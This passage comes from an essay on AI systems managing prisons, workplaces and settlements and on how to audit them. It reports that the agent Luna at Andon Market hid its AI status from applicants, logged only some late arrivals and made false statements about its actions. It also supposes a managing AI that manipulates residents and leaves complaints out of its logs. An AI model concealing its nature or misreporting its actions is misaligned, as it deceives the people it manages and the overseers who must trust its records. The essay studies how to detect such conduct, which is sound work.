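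The recruits also had advantages that the depositors lacked. They lived side by side, had arrived within a few weeks of one another and shared a grievance about the same contract. Each could see how many others were angry. Managers knew little about the new recruits and would have had trouble identifying who was likely to act first. A managing AI would have the same trouble with new residents, but much less after a year.

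### Speaking under surveillance

Experiments suggest that people speak differently when they know someone is watching, although the effect depends on who they are and what they think the watching is for. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance* (1975), Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo asked students for their views on legalising marijuana and told some of them that the police might see recordings of their answers. Of the students who heard this, 44 percent argued for legalisation, compared with 77 percent of those who didn't. The warned students also talked more about what "people" think and less about what they themselves thought.

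In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the US government monitors people online, then showed them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked if they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mostly affected people who thought the monitoring was justified. They became less willing to speak when they believed that others disagreed with them. If this holds elsewhere, the residents who trust a managing AI most might be the first to stop voicing unpopular opinions, including criticism of the AI.

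Monitoring by software may also provoke more resistance than monitoring by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in which people recalled, experienced or imagined being monitored by a person or an algorithm. In most of them, those monitored by an algorithm felt less free and criticised the monitoring more. In the last experiment, participants resisted less if they thought the algorithm was there to help them improve rather than to judge them. An operator could reduce resistance by describing its sensors as a wellbeing service, whether or not that was true.

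People in these experiments risked very little and could go home afterwards. Residents who depend on the observer for food and parole would probably be more careful. But they would also have months to get used to the sensors, and people often stop thinking about a camera they see every day. None of the three studies followed people for that long.

Surveillance also hinders organising more than it hinders complaining. Amrute describes how Indian police arrested activists who had edited a shared online document supporting the farmers' protests, using its record of who had made changes. She argues that most privacy protections cover individuals, whereas dissent is collective. A resident who can write freely in a private diary still can't use it to recruit others.

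### Who controls the air?

Residents of a space settlement could not go outside even to talk. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued since the late 2000s, most fully in *Extra-Terrestrial Liberty* (2013) and *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022), that space settlements will tend towards tyranny. No government can cut off the air on Earth, but on the Moon or Mars somebody must make oxygen and clean water continuously, and whoever runs the machines can threaten everyone's life.

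Cockell thinks this could happen even under a well-meaning government. One person who breaks a window or damages a pump could kill everybody, so the government has good reason to watch people closely and restrict where they go. It can describe almost any restriction as a safety measure, and most residents will agree because they are frightened too. Over time, residents may come to treat criticism as a kind of sabotage. A strike by the people who run the oxygen plant really would put lives at risk, so the authorities would have a strong argument for banning the most effective form of protest.

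His remedy is partly political, including a free press, independent courts and an education that encourages people to question authority. He also proposes what he calls freedom engineering, which means planning the physical design of a settlement so that nobody could easily dominate it. Designers would, for example, spread oxygen production across many separate plants under different owners and build several linked habitats so that people could move between them. These designs would give residents a limited ability to leave as well as a stronger voice.

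The planetary scientist Ian Crawford suggested an interplanetary federation, a higher level of government that would protect individuals against their own settlement. This would help only if the federation could act in time, and anyone who might intervene would be months of travel from Mars. The philosopher Tony Milligan has argued that people in such a fragile settlement would have to accept tighter limits on dissent than people on Earth do. That seems right for acts like disabling a pump, but the settlement's fragility is a poor reason to forbid a petition or a refusal to do laboratory work.

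Rulers also depend on the people they control. Sykes's guards relied on prisoners' work, and a ruler on Mars would need engineers to keep the oxygen plant running. If he cut off their air, he would soon run out himself. A managing AI would remove much of this protection if it could run and repair the plant alone, because nobody would have to agree to close a valve. It could also undo Cockell's engineering, since six oxygen plants with six owners offer little safety if the same software controls all of them.

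### Dissent through an AI agent

A managing AI could also become residents' only way to take part in politics. In *Bit-politeia*, Yang (2026) proposes an online community in which AI agents evaluate scientific research and reward it with a virtual currency. A blockchain (a shared record that members can't secretly alter) stores the agents' actions. The human members, whom Yang calls residents, can take part in community affairs only through an AI agent that each of them must authorise.

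The agent, which Yang calls the resident's "AI Superego", should first promote science and innovation, then the prosperity of the community, and last the resident's own rights and interests. It asks for the resident's opinions but may disregard any that conflict with its objectives or seem irrational.

This has some merit for judging research. Reviewers have rivals and friends, and an agent that filtered out their self-interest might be fairer than they are. A scientist who disliked the result would lose some virtual currency and could leave the website. But Yang also suggests using the mechanism to allocate resources throughout society, and the stakes would be very different if those resources were food and heating. A resident who thought his agent was misrepresenting him would have to complain through that same agent.

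The way the agents are organised would make collective dissent even harder. Agents work in groups of 3 to 25, small enough for one member to matter a great deal. Leaders elected by lower groups need approval from higher groups, which can also move any agent from one group to another. Residents can propose and vote on ordinary rules through their agents, but nobody can change the basic rules.

Yang relies on openness to prevent abuse. Apart from private transactions, everything the agents say to one another is recorded, so residents could check what their own agent said. Yang also argues that malicious agents could succeed only if they held more than half the seats in various groups. But Yang suggests building all the agents on the same open-source models with public instructions, to keep their characters consistent. If one agent dismissed a complaint about the heating as irrational, the others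 would probably dismiss it too, and a resident who searched the record would find that nobody else's agent had raised it.

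## Who answers for what the AI decides?

When a prison moves a man to a stricter wing by mistake, he needs someone who can explain the move and reverse it. Whoever made the mistake should also face a penalty, or it will probably happen again. An AI can produce an explanation, but nobody can sue or fine it, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it decides.

Software already takes part in decisions like this in American prisons and Greek refugee camps, but the most detailed account of an AI managing people comes from a gift shop.

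### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that looks for ways AI agents fail, handed a shop it had leased in San Francisco to Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The company gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open the shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the stock, set the prices, hired the staff and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

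Luna advertised the jobs online and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. This policy most affected applicants who would have refused the work if they had known Luna was an AI.

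Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'* recounts that, once the shop was open, Luna saw a worker on camera using a phone and tightened the staff handbook's phone rule. A human manager might have done the same, but Luna watched the staff, wrote the rules and judged who had broken them, much like the guards Sykes studied, who made accusations and then ruled on them.

The dismissal came in August. Luna's handbook provided for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna had lost track of its handbook by then. It formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to a Japanese summary by TechFeed.

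Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna suggested a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after a staff member replied that the worker had already had warnings. Luna also offered the alternative of a final warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

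Andon Labs was the legal employer, and its staff made the final decision. Yet the company announced this as the first case it knew of in which "an AI boss has fired a human employee", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). In the same announcement, it admitted that people had to remind Luna to act. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, leaves out the reminders and the human review. It classifies the case as an incident because the shop lost money, and does not count the lost job as a harm.

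Luna likewise told Sherwood News that the shop's success or failure was "on me". But if the worker had sued, Andon Labs would have had to defend the dismissal, and Luna's recommendation would have been a weak defence.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the lab would step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical. That threshold is lower than Sensay Island's, where existential risks would trigger the override assembly, but intervention still depends on someone noticing. Luna once approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California law, and Andon Labs would have faced any penalty. In the dismissal, people stepped in for a different reason, to get the AI to be stricter.

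California legislators passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025 to restrict employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about workers. Mintz's *California Passes “No Robo Bosses” Act* (2025) explains that the governor vetoed it that October, calling its restrictions too broad. A requirement for human review would have changed little at Andon Market, since people did review the dismissal.

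A worker on site may also have no power to fix a problem. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not take cash, a card or an app payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they finally bought arrived broken. The equivalent in a prison would be an officer who agrees that a man is in the wrong cell but cannot move him.

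### A shelf in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under another AI agent, Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs account saying that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

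The shelf was a good accountability device, since the staff controlled it, it needed no technical knowledge, and outsiders saw it every day. But it worked partly because the mistakes were physical objects. The baristas could not have put a badly planned rota or an unfair warning on it.

Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers at Andon Market described having an algorithm for a boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting". But they went home at night, and they could complain to friends their AI manager, Luna, knew nothing about, look for other work and rely on employment law. Their employer also wanted to hear about the AI's mistakes, because finding them was its business. A prisoner who fell out with a managing AI would still depend on it for food.

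### Security levels in Michigan

Michigan's pilot of its new classification system began as planned on December 1, 2026. The state's corrections department holds about 32,000 people and has four general-population levels (I, II, IV and V), with segregation above them. According to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, which reproduces the department's announcement, violence-prevention courses run at every level, but men at lower levels can move more freely and may have more opportunities.

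Until now, people made these decisions with the help of a form. Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification*, a committee appointed by the warden decides most classifications and must choose the least restrictive level consistent with safety and the prisoner's needs. A 2017 policy of the Michigan Department of Corrections already required staff to complete a standard screening form. Michigan is therefore replacing an occasional calculation on a form, rather than pure human judgment, with a calculation that software can update whenever new data arrives.

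Wilkins (2026) reports in *Prisons Using AI to Predict When Incarcerated People Will Commit Future Crimes* that the software comes from Recidiviz, which began as a data project at Google. The department does not call the tool AI in its announcement. Cartwright notes that Recidiviz describes its wider platform as using AI, but that it is unclear from the announcement how much weight the software carries and whether staff can override it.

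The department does not explain its figure of 30 percent better prediction, which can hardly refer to the share of all predictions that are correct. CBS News reports that Michigan's prisons had 355 assaults on employees and 527 on prisoners in 2025. Even if a different person committed each one, fewer than 3 percent of prisoners assaulted anybody that year. Predicting that no prisoner would be violent would therefore be right about 97 percent of the time, and a 30 percent improvement on that is impossible.

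The claim may mean that the new tool is better at picking out the few men who will assault someone. Suppose the old method put 1,000 men in its highest-risk group and 100 of them went on to commit an assault. A tool that was 30 percent better in this sense would pick a group of 1,000 in which 130 did. That would help the staff, but the other 870 men would live under tighter rules without having assaulted anyone. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

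News reports have already overstated the claim. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the aim as cutting the risk of future violence by 30 percent, but better prediction doesn't reduce violence by itself. Predictions are also hard to check once officials act on them. If a man at Level V stays out of fights, he might have been peaceful anyway, or the tighter rules might have stopped him, so the records can look the same whether the system was right or wrong about him.

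Daily Press also reports a case that shows why appeals matter. A man was past his earliest release date but did not get parole because his file listed him as a gang member. When officials reviewed the file, they found he had not been involved with the gang for years. They removed the label, he joined a programme, and he went home. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, which worked on the case, said the man would not have been released without the review. People made this mistake without using Recidiviz, but software that analysed the file daily would have kept finding the same false label and had no basis for identifying it as false.

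Under the rules, a prisoner who objects to a reclassification decision can file a grievance, which the department's own staff answer. This procedure suits a system in which a committee makes the decision. It is less clear what he could challenge if software re-examined his record every night and kept leaving him at Level IV, since nobody would have reclassified him. He might also want to challenge his score rather than his level, but the rules don't mention scores.

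Grievances are also easy to discount. In June 2026 Heidi Washington, the director of Michigan's corrections department, defended conditions in the state's prisons after three women died at one of them within a month. James (2026) reports in *Michigan prisons leader defends oversight of women’s prison after 3 deaths* that her letter to a member of Congress described prisoner grievances as common. They are common in most large prison systems, so a justified complaint about a risk score will arrive among thousands of others.

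The courts offer little help. Judge Oliver's 1974 ruling on START required a hearing before a major change in the conditions of confinement. But in *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), the Supreme Court limited this protection mainly to hardships that are atypical and significant compared with ordinary prison life. A move from Level II to Level IV would seldom qualify, and European rules for AI in prisons don't apply in Michigan.

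### The parole score in Louisiana

Louisiana developed a tool called TIGER to help decide which courses and support would keep a prisoner from reoffending. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, prisoners can't go before the parole board unless the tool rates them low risk. ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News reported in 2025 that nearly half the state's prisoners were rated moderate or high risk.

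The score relies heavily on facts from before a person's imprisonment, such as work history and age at first arrest, and ignores what the person has done inside. This is more defensible when the score is used to plan support, since someone who has never held a job may well need training. When it is used as a test for parole, nothing a man does in prison will improve his chances. The investigation also raised concerns about racial and economic disparities in the data. A score that counts past arrests and employment will reflect how police and employers treated people, even if race is not one of its inputs.

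Michigan's system differs from Louisiana's in important ways. It concerns security levels, state officials say it follows current behaviour, and they are testing it before deciding whether to use it more widely. But Louisiana shows that a tool's effect can change greatly without any change to its code. Engineers designed the state's tool as a planning aid, and legislators later used its scores to bar prisoners from parole hearings. The parole board can't correct a bad score because the prisoner never appears before it, and prison staff can say they are only applying the law.

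### Centaur and Hyperion

Greece introduced two surveillance systems in its camps for asylum seekers, starting with a new centre on Samos that opened in 2021. Centaur combines cameras and drones with software that analyses movement and sends alerts to a control room at the migration ministry in Athens. Hyperion uses identity cards and fingerprints at the gates to control who enters and leaves. The people who chose the system work on the mainland, and a resident whose fingerprint fails may have to persuade a guard that the machine is wrong.

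Greek civil society groups and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula asked the country's data protection authority to investigate in early 2022. In April 2024 the authority fined the ministry 175,000 euros and gave it three months to comply with the law. It found that the ministry's assessments of the systems' impact on privacy were incomplete, and that the ministry had not cooperated adequately with the investigation.

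This is the clearest example here of an outside body holding an operator to account. The authority could demand documents and impose a penalty, and it fined the ministry instead of a guard or a contractor. The residents did not have to start the case, which matters when the operator also decides whether they may stay in the country.

The case also took about two years, longer than many people stay in a camp. The fine was for how the ministry had introduced and documented the systems, not for what either system had done to any particular resident. It came out of public money, so the officials who approved the systems didn't pay it.

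### How responsibility gets lost

Several parties contribute to most of these decisions, and each can honestly say it did its part properly. Suppose software had been involved in the case of the man with the old gang label. The officer who recorded the label years earlier believed it was true. The vendor's program counted it because it was in the prison's records, the department had bought a program that performed well on average, and the parole board relied on the classification. All of them contributed to keeping him in prison, but none decided to keep an innocent man there because of a gang he had left.

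This can happen with very simple software. The Conversation describes a worker named Diallo who lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. A chain of automatic steps then shut him out, and his current managers, who were on his side, could neither explain what was happening nor stop it.

People affected by an AI's decision can sometimes take its vendor to court. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on liability for AI in the workplace, discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant sued the company behind the screening software instead of the employers that used it. Bringing a similar case takes lawyers and time, and a resident would have to know that a vendor exists and have some idea of which company it is.

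A common remedy is to have a person approve every decision, but people who approve software's recommendations all day may stop examining them. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, reported in 2021 that prison staff in Catalonia departed from a risk score called RisCanvi in only 3.2 percent of cases. The staff may have been careless, but it is also possible that the score was usually right, or that they filled in the form to get the result they already expected. To tell the difference, someone would have to insert scores known to be wrong and see how many the staff caught.

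Workload probably matters more than character. A Michigan committee that gave each of 32,000 prisoners 15 minutes once a year would need 8,000 hours. If the software's continuous updates led to monthly reviews, the same care would take 96,000 hours, and no department is likely to hire the extra staff for a system it bought partly for its speed. An approver also risks more by lowering a prisoner's level than by keeping it high. If he lowers a man's level against the software's advice and the man stabs someone, the file will name him as the person who overrode it, whereas he will probably face no consequences for leaving a harmless man at Level V.

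When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on whoever was closest, even if they had little control over what the system did. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside, while the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

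One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working with misleading instruments.

The same pattern recurred in 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But the company had given her the tedious job of watching a car that almost always drove itself. The nearest human has often done something wrong, which makes it easy to stop the investigation there.

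In a prison run by a managing AI, a wing officer would usually take the blame when the AI failed. He would read out decisions he had not made to men who could reach nobody else. If the AI ignored signs that a prisoner was suicidal, the inquiry might ask why the officer hadn't overridden it, without asking how many alerts he had to deal with that night. Prisoners would also be angry with him, and he might respond by using the AI as an excuse.

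People can also shift blame onto the system. Foxconn blamed its pay dispute on a computer error, which sounded as though nobody had chosen the terms. A prison governor who wanted to get rid of a troublesome prisoner could say that the system had recommended a transfer, even if he had set the system's objective himself. An investigator therefore has to find out who could have changed the decision at each stage, and what they knew when they let it stand.

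### The case for an AI manager

Defenders of AI managers can fairly ask what the alternative is. Human staff also bully, take revenge and favour their friends, and they seldom record why they acted. In September 2026, Michigan's civil rights agency charged the same corrections department with religious discrimination and retaliation against a Muslim prisoner (Samilton, 2026, *State civil rights agency charges Corrections Department with discriminating against Muslim inmate*). The charge is an allegation, and it will be hard to establish what the officers were thinking. Nobody can rerun the events with a Christian prisoner to see whether the officers would have treated him differently.

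Human institutions can also change the rules without telling anyone. Filter's *Lifers Fall Through the Cracks of the Prison Security Classification System* describes how people serving life sentences in Georgia could once earn a trusted status that let them apply for visits home. These visits became rare after 1996 and stopped in 2007. There was no memo or announcement, and the prisoners had no way to contest the change. Changing a managing AI's rules would at least require someone to alter a setting, which could leave a trace.

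An investigator can also rerun a software decision. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The older GPT-4o, tested separately, chose dismissal in only 20 percent of its runs. So the worker's job depended partly on which model the company had picked. This must often be true of human bosses as well, but an investigator cannot rerun the same case with different bosses to compare their decisions.

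The lab also replayed a hiring decision and found a weakness that one case would not have revealed. All 21 runs favoured a candidate whose application raised several concerns. After the lab reminded the models what the dismissed worker had done, 18 of the 21 wanted to check references first. When none of the candidate's referees could be reached, 17 runs still recommended hiring after a trial shift. The lab finally insisted on at least one reference and turned the candidate down. A prison could test for discrimination in the same way, by changing a prisoner's religion in the file and checking whether the recommended level changed.

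This is a strong argument, and it applies even to Louisiana's score. Because somebody had written down what the score counted, reporters could show that it ignored a man's conduct in prison. A parole board that privately disliked him for the same reasons would have been much harder to expose.

Luna's patience also has some merit. Together, Luna and Mona approved all 26 of their staff's leave requests, and Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the late worker much sooner. But AI managers may not stay this patient. In the replays, the more capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently, and Petersson warned that developers are training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals.

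### Who holds the logs?

A log can show that an AI treated someone unfairly only if it is accurate and someone with a reason to check can read it. Andon Market falls short on both. Luna formally recorded only six of 17 late arrivals, so anyone reviewing those entries alone would think the worker was fairly punctual. These gaps favoured the employee, but an AI that omitted eleven complaints about the heating would leave the same kind of gap. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), another AI-generated entry, also records that Luna made false statements about what it had done. An AI's log of its own actions is therefore its account of events, which may be incomplete or false.

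Published accounts of this case disagree, even though it is small and heavily reported. The Next Web says Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, whereas The Star says Luna routinely forgave the worker. They also name different versions of Claude as the model behind Luna, and rerunning the decision with the wrong version might produce a different result. Andon Labs presumably knows which model it used, but outsiders have to take its word.

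A user of the internet forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans. Luna replied in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consulted its board at Andon Labs when it got stuck. It gave some examples from that week. This is an AI's description of its own independence, written for a business that gets attention because people believe in that independence. It can't replace the raw log, which might have supported it.

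The results of replays also depend on what the investigator includes in them. Before Luna recommended dismissal, people had asked it whether the worker was really the right fit, which is a strong hint. If the replays included that question, they would show how the models respond to a hint, not whether any of them would have raised the matter unprompted. A prison department that ran its own replays could choose the wording and publish only the replays that made it look good.

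Andon Labs had good reason to publish its failures, since it sells its skill at finding them. A prison or a migration ministry has reason to hide its own. The Greek authority had legal backing and still found the ministry uncooperative. Marion's paper files were crude compared with anything a managing AI would keep, but the prison did not control who read them. Auditors working for Congress could open them, and the files showed that men had been punished for a work stoppage.

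The logs shouldn't be open to everybody, because they would contain residents' medical details, private messages and the names of informers. A prisoner needs access to his own record and a way to have an outsider examine the rest. To contest his security level in Michigan, he would want to see his score, the entries behind it and the date of each change. The department's announcement of the pilot doesn't say whether prisoners can see these.

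## What are the warning signs, and how can they be measured?

Residents may not know that an AI is manipulating them, and the AI's log may be incomplete. An outsider therefore needs other evidence, such as how often residents phone home or how long they wait for a transfer.

Regulators already look for similar signs of abuse by staff. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services in England, publishes signs of a "closed culture", its term for a poor culture that can lead to harm. Some are conditions that make abuse more likely, such as residents being unable to leave. Others suggest something has already gone wrong, such as few visitors, blanket restrictions, or conflicting accounts of the same event, for example when staff describe an assault as self-harm.

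The list is sensible, but the guidance gives no figures on how well the signs predict abuse. CQC's *Responding to challenge report and red flags tracker* (2025) announces a later analysis of red flags, drawn from ten years of inquiries into avoidable harm. Inquiries cover places where harm occurred, so they can't show how often the same signs appear where nothing went wrong. Suppose one care home in 100 is abusive, and a sign appears in 90 percent of abusive homes and 20 percent of the others. Only about 4 percent of the homes with the sign would be abusive, though the sign would still be worth following up.

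Some plausible signs also fail when researchers test them. Beck and Johnson (2012), in *Sexual Victimization Reported by Former State Prisoners, 2008*, analysed a survey of 18,526 former prisoners from American state prisons. A prison's size, crowding and number of prisoners per staff member did not predict sexual abuse. Freedom to go out predicted less abuse of women by other prisoners, but not less abuse by staff. Women reported abuse by other prisoners in 1.3 percent of stays at places that let at least half the prisoners out alone by day, compared with 5.0 percent at ordinary prisons. This difference remained after adjustment for the women's backgrounds and other features of the prisons, though officials may still have chosen safer women for the open places.

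The table applies this approach to a managing AI.

| Sign | Basis in evidence | Measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving becomes harder | CQC lists inability to leave as a risk; Beck and Johnson link freedom to go out with less abuse among women | Days from a request to leave or transfer until departure | Bad weather, or no free place elsewhere |
| Outside contact falls | CQC lists few visitors as a warning | Calls and visits per resident, from phone bills and the visitors' book | Residents have made friends inside |
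| Complaints fall but welfare doesn't improve | Research on silence in prisons and nursing homes | Complaints per 100 residents, set beside injuries, weight loss and room temperatures | Staff now solve problems before anyone files a form |
| Approval rises as contact falls | Theory, and chatbot users' high ratings for some conversations that disempowered them | Each resident's anonymous ratings, set beside their outside contact | People who settle in may like the place more and phone home less |
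| Overrides approach zero | Catalan prison staff rarely departed from a risk score | Share of decisions that staff change, and share of planted errors that they catch | The AI has improved |
| Rules change without notice | Georgia's prisons ended visits home without an announcement | Dated copies of the rules, compared with the system's settings | An emergency, such as an outbreak of disease |
| Similar residents get different treatment without explanation | Theory about stopping protests with selective favours | Comparison of matched residents; reruns with one detail changed | A confidential medical reason |
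| The AI becomes the only source of information about itself | Luna's incomplete records at Andon Market | Number of its claims that an outsider can check without its help | The only technician has left |

Of these eight signs, researchers have compared only two, restrictions on leaving and complaint counts, with separate measures of harm or quality. They mostly compared institutions with one another, but someone monitoring a managing AI would want to know what a change within one institution meant. The other six signs are inferred from single cases, related settings or theory. Nobody has tested any of the eight as a predictor of manipulation by a managing AI.

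### Why few complaints can be a bad sign

CQC counts a high or rising number of complaints as a warning, while the table lists a fall as one. Both can be right, because the number of complaints depends on how many problems residents have and what share of them they report. If residents have 100 problems a month and report 30 percent of them, the operator receives 30 complaints. If an AI then doubles the problems to 200 a month but residents report only 10 percent, the operator receives 20 complaints, a third fewer than before.

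Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, gave 15,499 American nursing homes two ratings, each from one to five stars. One used violations that inspectors found while investigating complaints, and the other used violations from routine inspections. The two ratings matched in only 30.9 percent of homes.

About one in 13 of the homes with five stars for complaints had a single star for routine inspections, compared with one in five of all homes, so a good complaint record is somewhat reassuring. But Peterson and Bowblis note that an absence of complaints may mean that people are pleased, don't know how to complain, find it difficult or fear retaliation. Routine inspections are also an imperfect check, because homes can often predict when inspectors will come and prepare.

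Complaint counts are especially hard to interpret when residents have trouble speaking for themselves. *Failing to Complain* (Bhattacharyya, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) looked at the tenth of American nursing homes with the highest proportion of residents with dementia. Investigators upheld fewer complaints about these homes than about homes in the middle range, even though the high-dementia homes had lower staffing hours. These homes may be better at dementia care, but it seems at least as likely that fewer of their residents could complain.

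Satisfaction surveys are a weaker warning sign than one might hope. Kwon and Qiu (2023), in *What Do Nursing Homes Receiving High Complaints Got to Do With Residents’ ...*, studied 629 homes in Ohio. Homes with many complaints two years in a row scored only 1.48 points lower on resident satisfaction, measured from 0 to 100.

Fear can keep people quiet even where retaliation is rare. *Silenced* (2024), a report on nursing homes, cites research in which 23 percent of residents worried about retaliation if they raised concerns. In interviews for *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes*, most relatives were afraid to give negative feedback, but only a few described worse care as a result. An investigator who looked only for retaliation would miss most of this fear.

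Prison figures also leave out people who never managed to file a complaint. Federal prisoners in the United States normally have to get the form from staff and hand it back to staff. The Marshall Project's *In Federal Prisons, Some Guards Use Fear and Violence to Stifle Complaints* (2026) describes prisoners who said officers refused them forms, destroyed their paperwork or punished them for complaining. One prisoner didn't have enough postage stamps to post an appeal about missing stamps. A woman held at the federal prison in Dublin, California, said an officer came to her cell and quoted from her complaint in front of everyone.

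Federal prisons granted fewer than 2 percent of the grievances filed in 2023. They rejected or closed most of the others for procedural errors and similar reasons, so the low approval rate doesn't show that the complaints were unfounded. Beck and Johnson found that only 21 percent of former prisoners who had unwilling sexual contact with staff had reported it to anyone working at the facility.

Changes in totals over time can also be misleading. According to a May 2026 GAO report, the annual number of sexual abuse allegations against federal prison staff fell from 575 in 2018 to 340 in 2021, then rose to 584 in 2022, though the last two years' figures are preliminary. Prosecutors later charged ten employees at Dublin with abuse allegedly committed between 2016 and 2022, so the fall doesn't mean that prisoners there were becoming safer. The rise in 2022 could reflect more abuse, a greater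 willingness to report it, or a return to normal after the pandemic.

An investigator can learn more by checking which groups of residents rarely complain. *Why do women and young people in custody not make formal complaints* (2015), a study for the British prisons ombudsman, set out to explain why these groups complained less than their share of the prison population would suggest. Someone monitoring an AI that manages a closed community could likewise compare complaint rates between residents with and without visitors, or between those who talk to the AI a lot and those who avoid it.

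A managing AI that took complaints by voice at any hour would make complaining easier, so the number of complaints should rise at first, even if conditions stayed the same. If complaints fell as soon as the system arrived, while problems such as cold rooms continued, someone should investigate the cause.

### How many residents should an auditor interview?

Counting complaints is easy, and auditors can also visit and talk to residents, but these visits don't always uncover abuse. An audit of the Dublin prison in 2021 and 2022, during the period covered by the charges, rated it 100 percent compliant with national standards on sexual abuse. GAO explains that such audits check whether a prison has the required policies and training, and that auditors have no specific instructions to detect ongoing abuse. Official guidance recommends about 30 hours for interviews at a prison with 1,000 to 2,500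 people, but the Bureau of Prisons' contract allows 25.5 hours for the entire visit.

Even an auditor who is looking for manipulation could easily miss it if it affects only a few people. Suppose an AI is manipulating two of 100 residents, the same 2 percent that a chatbot learned to target in the experiment with simulated users. If the auditor picks 20 residents at random, the chance that the sample includes neither of the two is (80/100) × (79/99), or about 64 percent.

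If two of a community's 100 residents are being manipulated, an auditor who picks residents at random must interview 78 to have at least a 95 percent chance of meeting one or both of the two. With 77 interviews, the chance of missing both is 5.1 percent. In general, if M of N residents are manipulated and the auditor interviews n, the chance of missing all M is C(N − M, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a.

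| Residents | Manipulated | Interviews for a 95 percent chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 777 |

If the AI manipulates 2 percent of the prisoners in a prison of 1,000, that is 20 people, and a random sample of 14 percent will very likely include at least one of them. In a small community, 2 percent may be only one or two people, so the auditor has to interview nearly everyone. For a polar crew of twelve, there is little point in sampling. Interviewing everyone also protects those who speak up. If an auditor meets three crew members and then criticises the AI, the rest of the crew can probably guess who talked.

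These figures hold only if the auditor recognises manipulation in every affected resident they interview. If each interview with an affected resident had only a 50 percent chance of revealing it, and the two results were independent, an auditor who interviewed all 100 residents would still miss both cases a quarter of the time.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding manipulated residents by choosing some interviewees deliberately. Suppose both manipulated residents are among the 25 with the least outside contact. Interviewing 20 of those 25 would miss both only 3 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for 20 people chosen at random from the whole community. But if neither is in that group, the auditor will miss both.

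It is safer to combine the two methods, as American prison audits do. The PREA Resource Center, which provides guidance on these audits, sets a minimum of 16 interviews for a prison with 51 to 100 people, half random and half targeted. In a community of 100, the eight random interviews alone would miss both manipulated residents 85 percent of the time, so the result would depend heavily on how well the auditor chose the other eight. The auditor should choose those eight using phone bills and visitors' books, because an AI that supplied the names could leave some out.

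### Finding an effect when everyone is exposed

Interviews may show that residents have changed, but not why. Li and colleagues point out that someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant may have turned to it because they were already isolated. A closed community also has no comparison group of its own if everyone in it lives under the same AI.

Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate people's "natural shifts", meaning how they would have changed without the system. They add that owners of deployed AI systems rarely let outsiders study them, because the findings could damage the owners' reputations. An operator that wanted a credible measure of the system's influence would have to plan for outside study before switching it on.

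The most useful step is to measure residents' contact, health and opinions before the AI starts. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these later, especially if the AI has influenced residents' memories of that period. The measurements should cover several months, because a holiday or a fight could make a single week unrepresentative. Someone other than the operator should keep the results.

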